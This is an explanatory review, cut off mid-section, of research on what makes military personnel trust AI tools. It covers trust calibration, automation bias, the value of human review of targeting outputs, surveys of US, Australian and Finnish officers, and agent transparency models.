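# What makes military personnel trust AI: transparency, human oversight and fit with existing work

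## What does it mean to trust a military AI system?

Trust in military artificial intelligence (AI) is service members' willingness to depend on an AI system in a risky situation because they expect it to perform. Armed forces now use AI to find targets, plan operations and draft staff work. Most of these tools only advise, so a person decides whether to take the advice. That person loses the benefit of a good tool by trusting it too little, or passes on a poor tool's mistakes by trusting it too much.

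Many things may affect this trust, and the people who build and field the tools largely control three of them. The first is transparency, meaning what a system lets its user know about its actions, reasons, expected results, uncertainty and limits. An explanation, which is a stated reason for one particular output, is one form of transparency. The second is human oversight, a person's authority and practical ability to review, change or stop what the system does. The third is the tool's fit with a unit's workflow, the established sequence of tasks, roles, software and approvals the unit follows to do its work.

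### Three kinds of tool

The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence feeds and other data for US commanders, is a prominent tool for finding targets. An analyst using such software might see a vehicle labelled as a missile launcher in an overhead image and have to decide whether to pass it on. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it recommends or ranks options that a person may accept or reject.

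Language models, which generate text on request, do a different sort of staff work. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for tasks involving controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Staffs can use it to draft plans and logistics papers. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a 2025 trial of another planning tool at Nellis Air Force Base. It produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable. But the trial lasted only two weeks, the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners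 still had to finish.

In a partly unmanned supply convoy, soldiers drive the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that this would expose 37 per cent fewer soldiers to danger than current practice. The soldiers in the lead truck cannot approve each movement of the trucks behind them. Konaev and colleagues point out that soldiers in the convoy need to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle.

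### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research uses definitions that Lee and See wrote with machines such as autopilots in mind, in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system provides. Lee and See connect the two through a chain taken from social psychology. Information and experience form beliefs about the system, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

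An operator may trust an AI tool but not rely on it, because there is no time to use it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on tools they don't trust. An analyst whose commander has told the section to use a targeting tool relies on it whatever the analyst thinks of it. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, adds that reliance can be accidental, as when a user hits the wrong button and happens to do the right thing. The paper also treats reliance as a matter of degree, since a person can follow a system while watching it closely, or hand over small tasks before large ones.

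Researchers disagree about where "trust" belongs on Lee and See's chain. Some use the word for an expectation, some for a willingness to be vulnerable, and a few for the behaviour itself. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines it as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably. This definition is very close to reliance, although his survey asked officers to rate how far they trusted a system, which sounds more like an attitude. He also lists "calibrated trust" among other scholars' names for the same idea, whereas Lee and See use that phrase to add a further condition. Two studies of "trust" can therefore be about different things.

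A more basic objection is that trust doesn't apply to machines at all. Trusting a person usually involves some belief about their goodwill, and critics hold that software has no motives. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) take the objection seriously and require only positive expectations about how the system will behave, not beliefs about its motives. They keep vulnerability, which most definitions share. This approach seems right for the cases above, since the analyst needs to know whether the label on the vehicle is correct and what follows if it isn't.

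Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the task at hand. US defence documents also use the term "justified confidence". Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse. Trust can be at the right level overall and still be wrong in particular conditions. For example, if a target-recognition tool does well in open desert and badly under trees, an analyst who gives it the same middling trust everywhere may trust it too little in the desert and too much under trees. In Lee and See's terms, this analyst's trust lacks specificity, since it does not follow changes in what the system can do from one function or moment to the next.

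It also follows that more trust is not always better. Distrust of a bad system is well calibrated.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine, and it produces two types of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when an analyst forwards a school bus that the software has labelled a launcher. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the analyst never looks at an unlabelled launcher in the corner of the image. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study of 25 pilots that tested for both. All the pilots shut down an engine after a false automated fire warning, although the other engine readings were normal, and they missed 55 per cent of the problems about which the automation gave no alert. More experienced pilots were less likely to detect the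 failures. The study was small and used older, rule-based automation, so its rates are weak evidence about Maven, but the distinction between the two errors still applies.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

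Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that show up over many decisions, once somebody has checked the machine's answers. Accepting or rejecting a single answer does not prove either one, because the user does not know at the time whether the machine is right.

### Degrees of human control

Under manual control, a person does the task and decides each step. A mixed-initiative system divides control between human and machine. For example, software might draw up three routes for a convoy and leave the choice and any changes to an officer. In a supervised system, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A fully autonomous system carries out its task without a person overseeing it as it runs.

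Military writing often describes human oversight in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed, a human "on the loop" can step in, and a system with the human "off the loop" runs alone. Writers use these terms loosely. Lushenko, for example, applies "on the loop" to systems whose recommendations people supervise. A larger problem is that the terms describe a person's place in the process but not how much that person checks.

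Agent Network is a set of AI agents that the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence feeds continuously and give commanders targeting options. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes the official assurance that the tools do not select targets autonomously. A human is therefore "in the loop", but that phrase applies whether the person studies the underlying images for an hour or looks at the list of options for four seconds.

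The 2003 Patriot accident, which Konaev and colleagues recount, shows that requiring a human command can do little to prevent a machine's error. A US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Relying on that classification, an officer gave a command necessary for the launch, ordering the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, the order led within seconds to a launch, which killed the pilot. Investigators put part of the blame on "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

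### When review helps: a worked example

Suppose a tool that sorts vehicles into military and civilian is right in 90 of 100 cases, while an operator working alone is right in 75. The operator then reviews the tool's output and makes the final decision. If the operator overrides 5 of the 90 correct outputs and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, the pair gets 90 − 5 + 6 = 91 right, one more than the tool alone.

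In general the result is 90 − r + c, where r is the number of correct outputs the operator rejects and c is the number of errors the operator corrects. Review raises accuracy only when c is larger than r, however accurate the operator is when working alone.

| What the operator does | Good advice rejected | Errors corrected | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
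| Overrides selectively | 5 | 6 | 91 |
| Catches as many errors, but doubts more | 12 | 6 | 84 |
| Seldom overrides, and chooses badly | 3 | 1 | 88 |
| Always prefers own judgment | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75 |

The bottom row gives averages, assuming that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. This operator catches three-quarters of the tool's errors but still leaves 15 fewer cases correct overall, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the operator overrides some of them. To break even, the operator must be nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. More accurate tools are harder to improve by review, and the required ratio rises to 99 for a tool that is right 99 times in 100.

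A change in conditions can reverse this. Suppose fog cuts the tool's accuracy to 60 in 100, and the selective operator still corrects 60 per cent of errors and overrides about one correct output in 18. Together they get about 81 right, 21 more than the tool alone. An operator who had stopped checking because the tool was usually right would get 60.

The sums also count every mistake equally, but some targeting mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly marking a civilian vehicle for attack does ten times the harm of letting a military one go, an operator who rejects 12 good recommendations to stop 6 such attacks has reduced the total harm, even though accuracy fell from 90% to 84%.

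Kahn and colleagues use four categories that fit the example. The selective operator has 85 instances of correct use, 6 of correct rejection, 5 of algorithm aversion and 4 of automation bias. The total of 91 correct decisions does not show that the same person made both kinds of error on the same day.

### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it on a scale or to agree or disagree with statements about AI. Such surveys do measure an attitude, but often toward AI in general rather than the specific tool people use. Lushenko warns that the wish to give approved answers is likely to be strong in the military, where leaders set the tone for adopting new technology. Ratings can also be a poor guide to behavior. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, West Point cadets and young members of the public had nearly equal trust scores (0.61 and 0.59 out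 of 1), but the cadets changed their answers after advice about half as often.

Conjoint experiments refine the survey by describing hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Respondents choose between systems or, as in Lushenko's study of senior officers, rate each one. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the answers, which people are bad at reporting themselves. But respondents never see a system work or fail, and combining features at random can produce strange systems, such as Lushenko's own example of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

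Other experiments measure reliance directly. A participant gives an answer, receives advice and may then change the answer. A researcher who knows the correct answer can judge whether the participant used the advice well, but cannot tell whether a participant switched out of trust, self-doubt or boredom. The design also makes people form a view before seeing the machine's advice, which staff in a busy targeting cell may not do. It is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, which occur when the machine gives no alert.

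Konaev and colleagues note that some laboratories instead measure trust through brain activity or facial expressions. These signals can reveal vigilance or anxiety in real time, but a tense operator may distrust the machine or just be worried about the mission.

Use in the field has the realism that all of these lack, but it is the hardest to interpret. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official attributed the growth to enthusiasm, saying that people see what the system can do and want to sign up. But the department was also pushing Maven out to every command in the middle of a war with Iran, and in March its deputy secretary had directed leaders to make it a formal programme of record. The user count therefore doesn't show how many users were enthusiasts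 and how many were sceptics who had little choice.

It also cannot show whether trust in Maven is warranted. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief crediting the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that figure measures output and speed, not accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. That finding cannot serve as an error rate either, because those were early experiments and civilian harm depends on commanders' rules and choices as well as on software.

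## What do service members say would make them trust AI?

Senior American officers say they would trust AI most if it killed few civilians, rarely misidentified a target and left people some control. The most detailed evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 and published in January 2026. His respondents were students at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania and the US Naval War College in Rhode Island, most of them aged 36 to 55. The services choose their future generals and admirals from such officers, who will influence how their forces develop AI tools and train with them.

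Lushenko reports nearly 100 high-quality responses in a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Each officer rated nine hypothetical systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings, which is enough to detect fairly small differences between features. But he surveyed the officers he could reach, and he warns that they do not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

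### How the experiment worked

Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army uses "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a peer adversary. The survey software described the technology by nine features and set each of them at random:

- platform: ground, air or space
- purpose: strikes, or non-lethal work such as intelligence collection, relaying communications or protection
- precision: moderate, substantial or maximum
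- autonomy: manual, mixed-initiative or full
- civilian deaths: 0–2 at the lowest, with higher levels such as 20–22 and 200–220
- American soldiers saved, also starting at 0–2
- contribution to the mission: low, medium or high
- regulation: none, US or international
- another country using the technology: China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia

The officer then rated the system from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals .25 and the neutral midpoint is .50.

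He gives many of the results as marginal means. The marginal mean for a feature is the average rating of all the systems that had it, whatever their other features were. It was .59 for fully autonomous systems and .68 for mixed-initiative systems. Both groups had much the same mix of precision levels and civilian death tolls, which ranged from hardly any to hundreds, so autonomy itself accounts for the gap of .09.

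These figures are average scores, not percentages of officers. A mean of .68 is about 3.7 on the original five-point scale and .59 is about 3.4, so both fall between neutrality and mild trust.

Lushenko's other statistic, the average marginal component effect, is how much the average rating changes when one feature changes from a chosen baseline, such as from no regulation to international regulation. Because the officers gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, it is safer to read the effect as a change in the average rating than as a change in the probability of trust, which is how Lushenko describes it.

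### What moved the ratings

Civilian deaths mattered most. Systems that caused the most civilian deaths averaged .47, slightly below neutral and .31 lower than systems that killed at most two civilians.

Average trust was .59 at moderate precision, .62 at substantial precision and .70 at maximum precision, so most of the increase came between the last two levels. One officer seems to treat high accuracy as a condition for removing the human, writing that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy".

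Officers trusted mixed-initiative systems most (.68) and fully autonomous ones least (.59). Manually operated AI fell between the two and was statistically distinct from both, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Lushenko doesn't establish why officers trusted manual systems less than mixed-initiative ones. Perhaps they saw little use in an AI that a person must operate at every step. Their reasons for trusting fully autonomous systems least are much clearer from their written comments, where several said that a human must make the final decision. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote, while accepting that it would be a big part of the future.

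Officers also trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, though on average they hardly cared who did the regulating. Trust averaged .67 for systems under international regulation and .66 for those under US regulation. International regulation raised trust by .09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasizes international rules, and one respondent argued that these mattered more than domestic law, but the difference between .67 and .66 is not statistically significant.

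Here are the main effects side by side, with the last column converting them back to the scale the officers used.

| Change in the system | Shift in trust (0 to 1) | Shift in points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −.31 | −1.2 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +.11 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-initiative to full autonomy | −.09 | −0.4 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +.09 | +0.4 |
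| Strikes to intelligence collection | +.07 | +0.3 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +.05 | +0.2 |

Human control matters about as much as accuracy and less than a third as much as civilian harm. Even if human control and regulation both count as oversight, their combined effect is .18, well below the .31 for civilian harm. Neither the platform nor which other country used the technology made a meaningful difference.

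Maximum precision raised trust by more than full autonomy lowered it (+.11 against −.09), but the effects don't simply add up for strikes. Lushenko found that combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by .12, whereas mixed-initiative control of non-lethal tasks raised it by about .10. An officer might accept a self-directing reconnaissance drone because it is accurate, but refuse an equally accurate one that fires.

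The effect sizes also depend on the ranges Lushenko chose. Civilian deaths ranged from almost none to hundreds or more, while even the least precise system was described as "moderate". If he had included a system that often hit the wrong target, precision would probably have had a larger effect. The table therefore ranks only these particular changes, and doesn't show that officers always care three times as much about casualties as about control.

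Another reason to think the experiment understates the importance of oversight is that officers learned each system's civilian death toll before they rated it. In a real war nobody knows the toll in advance, and one reason to keep a person in control is to hold it down. That reason doesn't apply when the scenario fixes the number of deaths. The .09 measures how much officers value human control apart from the stated outcomes, presumably because they want somebody to answer for the decision.

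In written comments, officers weighed civilian deaths against American lives saved. One would distrust any system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save two soldiers at most, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans. In the ratings, trust fell once civilian deaths passed 20–22, however much the system helped the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against theorists who argue that remote weapons erode soldiers' moral restraint. That conclusion seems too strong, because the officers were judging printed casualty figures and were not under fire. He acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

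### What the experiment leaves out

Lushenko presents his results as evidence about "strategic-level decision-making", in which leaders decide whether and how to use force. But his scenario doesn't put anyone in that position. It describes a technology with a platform, a strike mission and a count of dead civilians, which sounds more like a drone than like software that compares war plans. In his summary for the Modern War Institute, he says the same ratings show what makes officers trust machines "on the battlefield".

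His defence is that senior officers connect tactics to strategy as part of their job and probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. That is possible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because all the scenarios described the same kind of war and none varied the level of decision. He suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios to his survey. Until then, the results apply most directly to new battlefield technology. They probably apply less well to a language model that drafts orders, which few respondents are likely to have pictured when they read about ground, air and space platforms.

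None of the nine features concerned transparency either. Officers didn't learn whether the system gave reasons, displayed its uncertainty or allowed anyone to inspect its data. Lushenko argues that his random and sometimes odd combinations of features imitate the uncertainty created by "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex for users to understand. But every system in the experiment was equally opaque, so the ratings can't show whether officers would have trusted a more transparent one. They also can't show whether fit with existing work affects trust. Soldiers who try out prototypes in field exercises are better placed to judge that fit.

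A conjoint experiment can only rank the features it includes, so this one doesn't show that officers care less about these things than about casualties. Officers may also have made assumptions about the missing features, for example that a system with "maximum precision" had been thoroughly tested.

A harder problem is that Lushenko defines trust in terms of reliable performance, but many officers were probably also rating whether they approved of the system. A system can kill 200 civilians while performing exactly as expected, and an international agreement doesn't make a sensor more accurate. If officers had rated reliability alone, neither civilian deaths nor an international agreement should have affected their answers so much.

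Lushenko showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and the two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. The officers were not clicking at random, but their consistency doesn't show which attitude their answers reflected.

### Approving systems they do not trust

Lushenko (2023) asked about trust and approval separately in another survey, run at the same two colleges in the same month. *AI and the future of warfare*, his article on the survey for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, sorts military AI into four types by whether it informs tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine provides the oversight.

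| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur | Minotaur |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic | Singleton |

In centaur warfare, AI might help find an enemy arms cache while people keep control of the attack. In minotaur warfare, a machine directs the humans, for instance by steering ground patrols. In mosaic warfare, commanders use algorithms to forecast the enemy's moves or plan supplies, but keep overall supervision. In singleton warfare, the machine has wide latitude to shape the strategy.

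Each officer read one scenario. Four groups each read about a different type of warfare, and a fifth, the baseline group, read about an AI technology with no mention of its level or overseer. The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for singleton warfare and 10.5 per cent lower for mosaic warfare. Support for singleton warfare was 18.3 per cent lower.

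Mosaic and singleton warfare both involve strategic decisions but differ in who oversees them, so the gap in trust between them suggests that officers value human oversight. Yet officers trusted mosaic warfare, which has human oversight, less than the technology in the baseline scenario, which did not mention oversight. They may have pictured something modest and familiar in the baseline scenario and grown warier when they read that AI would help set strategy.

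Lushenko concludes that officers "consistently prefer human control", but of the four types in his study, they most supported minotaur warfare, in which the machine is in control. Their support for it was higher than their trust in it, and the difference was statistically significant. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox".

He suggests that officers feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences, because emerging Army and Navy concepts are based on minotaur warfare. He is blunter in a podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". In his account, their leaders keep telling them that AI will change war and that the United States must use it to stay ahead.

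A less troubling explanation is that trust depends on how well people expect a system to perform, while support also depends on the alternatives. An officer might expect a machine-run targeting system to make a fair number of mistakes and still want it, because a slower human process would lose the battle. People support many things they don't fully trust, including some allies.

The survey doesn't show which account is right, since both predict high support and low trust. Deference to leaders would be more worrying, because officers' approval would then provide little independent information about the system. Either way, asking officers whether they favour adopting a system doesn't reveal whether they trust it.

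Lushenko also found that officers trusted military AI more if they thought the United States had a moral obligation to use it abroad, or that other countries' adoption left the United States no choice. Officers with more education trusted it less. He did not assign these beliefs or education levels at random, so they may not cause the differences in trust. An officer who already trusts AI could easily come to believe that the country must have it.

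These results come from a convenience sample divided into five groups, so small differences between the groups deserve little weight. However, the survey undercuts one assumption behind the conjoint experiment. If officers' trust changes with the level of decision, as Lushenko reports here, ratings of battlefield technology may not apply to decisions made in the war room.

### Do younger officers want the same things?

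In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. He reports in the Modern War Institute summary that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentify targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission.

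The cadets had apparently noticed the errors and decided that winning was worth them, and Lushenko says that misplaced optimism doesn't explain their decision. That may be even more worrying than optimism, since the people harmed when a target is misidentified are often not the ones who win.

A separate paper, Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), examines the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko says the research found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they now trust AI in strategic decisions. Sparrow, a philosopher, also cautions on the podcast against deferring to people who grew up with computers, who may have learned that the old fears were silly or may have stopped noticing that they were right. The cadets' higher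 ratings are consistent with either explanation, and they don't show how a cadet will act once a machine gives advice.

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a survey from early 2019 of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The survey asked how willing they were to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". It described four versions of the robots, and a later paper, Galliott and Wyatt's *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes...* (2021), gives the wording for each.

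| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator, who controls every function | 3.3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6.0% |
| Decide how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | about 32% |
| Create and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input, and learn from mistakes | about 47% |

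The last two figures are calculated from other shares that Galliott and Wyatt give. The share of cadets who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons was 48.2 per cent in the Army, 50 per cent in the Air Force and 41.9 per cent in the Navy, or about 47 per cent when weighted by the size of each group. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling, but there is a majority only if some of the undecided are counted as unwilling.

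Reluctance clearly grows as human control shrinks, and it rises most at the third robot. But several things change at that point. The third robot is the first that can decide how to use force and the first to work without direct oversight. The fourth can go anywhere, sets its own tasks and teaches itself, which makes it much closer to science fiction than to a weapon that selects targets in a marked zone. Lushenko's experiment varied autonomy independently of purpose, so it can separate dislike of lethal machines from dislike of unsupervised ones, which the Australian survey can't do.

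The Australians also could not choose between a shared system and a manual one, as the Americans could. They had almost no objection to their first robot, which needed an operator for every function. The American officers rated manual AI lower, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because a cadet may be willing to deploy with a remote-controlled robot without trusting it much.

When the cadets rated how important various risks were, over 86 per cent called the accuracy of targeting important, followed by safety (83 per cent), loss of human control (75.5 per cent) and accountability (59.4 per cent). When they rated benefits, between 83 and 89 per cent thought it important to reduce harm to civilians, allies and their own forces, but fewer than 12 per cent thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants.

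The Australian cadets, like the American officers, put accuracy and avoiding harm first, with human control not far behind. This ordering is more credible because two quite different methods produced it. The Australian ratings are the weaker evidence because they involved no trade-offs. Cadets could rate accuracy, safety and control all as important, and most did.

Finnish officers are closer in experience to Lushenko's war-college students. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. In total, 134 officers responded, 69 per cent of those invited, and most had ten to fifteen years of service. They rated their agreement with six statements, half of them about AI, and could explain their answers.

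Many respondents objected to the statement that advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers. They said a person must make the decisions, especially when lives are at stake. A few made exceptions, saying AI might issue an order when there was practically no alternative, or might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

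Turunen and Keinonen sum up the officers' demand as "Human-on-the-Loop", meaning that humans can step in, but in many of the comments the officers ask for humans to have the last word. A rule that humans must be able to step in would permit a good deal that a rule giving them the last word would not. The American, Australian and Finnish respondents all want a human involved, but they don't clearly agree on what that human should do.

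British officers can't be added to the comparison, although Lushenko tries to include them by citing Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, as evidence that senior officers on British staff-college courses judge AI by much the same factors as the Americans he studied. That study is about human augmentation, which it defines as using science or technology to push a person's performance beyond normal human capabilities. It builds on nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy, and transparency and accountability. Some of these matter for AI too, but officers' views on augmenting soldiers are poor evidence of whether they would trust an AI targeting tool.

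### Wanting to understand the system

The surveys outside the United States partly fill the gap on transparency. In work on the design of autonomous weapons, Galliott and Wyatt asked future Australian officers about factors such as how well they could understand a system, how easy it was to use and how well it fitted the operational context. They also asked about specific aids, including a description of what the robot planned to do, a statement of its confidence level in its decisions and confirmation that it had understood a command.

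They found that ease of use would be a smaller barrier to trusted deployment than the lack of "robust, transparent and reliable decision-making processes" and of a meaningful way to monitor the system. This makes sense for officers who may have to answer for what a robot does. But the finding groups transparency with reliability, so it doesn't show which one cadets would give up when a more accurate system is harder to understand.

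Ease of use is about the controls, so the result also doesn't show that fit with existing work is unimportant. A robot can be simple to operate and still be a nuisance to a platoon that has to carry its batteries.

The Finns gave more conditional answers. Their survey asked whether they could "directly rely on the common operational picture" that an AI system generated, meaning the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Turunen and Keinonen report that many would do so only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI already produced a better picture than people did, because it could combine more data and made fewer mistakes than one human. Even so, respondents wanted a person to help interpret the picture.

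An officer can trust a system because it has been tested, because it has a good track record or because they understand how it works. Only the last reason requires transparency. Officers can rely on a well-tested system without understanding it, as most drivers rely on their brakes. The Finnish answers don't show how many officers would accept testing without understanding.

Turunen and Keinonen go further and say that the American, Australian and Finnish studies all found that trust rises as officers understand how a system works. For the American study they cite Lushenko's 2023 article, which doesn't support this claim. Its survey varied the level of decision and the type of oversight, but not how much officers were told about how the AI worked. Its closest finding was that better-educated officers trusted AI less, which points in the opposite direction. The Australian and Finnish answers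 are good evidence that officers want to understand these systems, but none of these surveys tested whether an explanation would raise their trust.

### Rivals and rules

The groups differ most over how much rivals' use of AI matters. In the conjoint experiment, respondents' trust did not depend on whether China, Russia or a friendly country also used the technology. A few respondents counted Chinese use against a system because China might have developed ways to defeat it. The Finns, who have a long border with Russia, saw an adversary's use of AI as one of the main arguments for having it.

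This was clearest when Turunen and Keinonen suggested to the officers that AI should do only routine data collection and monitoring. Several called such a limit a deliberate weakening of their own forces. Opposition to limits also grew between the two surveys. By autumn 2025 most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that restraint would give the adversary the advantage. Different officers took the course in different years, which may partly explain such a large change in two years.

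Either geography or the wording of the questions could explain the contrast with the Americans. The Finnish statement was about what armed forces should do with AI, which is a matter of approval, while Lushenko asked officers to rate their trust. A Russian AI programme is a good reason for Finland to want its own, but it isn't evidence that the Finnish one works. Lushenko's four-types survey fits the explanation based on wording less well, because officers who felt that foreign adoption pressured the United States to adopt AI too were also more trusting. However, this was a correlation, not a response to anything he varied.

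We also can't tell whether the Finnish officers trust regulated systems more, as American officers did. Turunen and Keinonen asked respondents to assume that there were no legal obstacles and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution, so the officers had much less reason to bring up either issue.

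## Does showing how a system works lead to better-placed trust?

Showing people how a system works can lead to better-placed trust if it helps them tell the system's good advice from its bad advice. In the most favourable experiment, people who saw an AI planner's reasons and uncertainty accepted more of its good plans and rejected more of its bad ones. In other experiments, extra information made no difference or led people to make mistakes. Australian and Finnish officers say they want to understand AI systems, but most of the evidence on how this understanding affects decisions comes from civilians or from participants who were not clearly service members.

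### What a system can show

Suppose planning software recommends that an unmanned supply truck take the northern road to an outpost, although the southern road is shorter. An operator must accept or reject the route, and the display could show five kinds of information to help.

| Kind of information | What the operator might see | Level in the SAT model |
|---|---|---|
| Current action and goal | The truck is at the depot and must reach the outpost by noon; a dashed line marks the northern road | 1 |
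| Reasons | The southern road crosses a bridge that may not bear the truck's weight | 2 |
| Predicted result | Arrival at 11.40 with a quarter of the fuel left | 3 |
| Uncertainty | The weather report is six hours old, and fog could add half an hour | 3 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses | The planner's arrival times are usually right on paved roads and often wrong on dirt tracks after rain | 3 |

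The levels come from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Level 1 covers what the system is doing and proposes to do. Level 2 covers why, including the constraints behind the choice. Level 3 covers what will probably happen and how reliable that forecast is. The last row of the table could also go under Level 2, since Chen and colleagues list past performance at both levels.

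Each kind of information can expose a different mistake. An operator can see from the first row alone that the planner has the wrong outpost. An operator who knows that engineers strengthened the bridge yesterday needs the second row to see that the planner's reason no longer holds. The note about the weather report is a reason to ask for a newer one, and the planner's record on dirt tracks is a reason to allow extra time even when the display shows no uncertainty about the arrival time.

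The SAT levels don't have to build on one another, as the stages in Endsley's theory do. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. In a 2017 review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

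Chen and colleagues write of the model that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". Their aim is calibrated trust, so if the display shows that the planner is unreliable, the operator's trust should fall.

Putting information on a screen doesn't guarantee better-placed trust. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* distinguishes between what a system outputs, how the user interprets it and what the user understands as a result. For example, an operator can read a bridge's weight limit correctly on a route planner and still not realise that the planner takes its limits from an old list. The paper also cites research finding that fewer than 1 per cent of studies of explainable AI (methods for making a model's decisions understandable to people) include any interaction with users.

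Uncertainty is especially hard to display well. Few people would see much difference between a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success and one with a 99 per cent chance, although the first fails five times as often. Chen and colleagues note that the difference looks much larger when expressed as odds of 19 to 1 and 99 to 1. They recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, and training for the people who will read them, but they admit that research on the best format is far from clear.

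### An experiment in which transparency helped

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the SAT model. Participants played the operator of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an AI agent offered a first-choice plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them using the agent's information and a set of intelligence messages. Bhaskara's account of the study doesn't describe the participants as military.

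Each participant used three versions of the display, for eight missions per version. The first showed only the plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and suitability, in a text box and a graphic. The third also marked what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions with every version, because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

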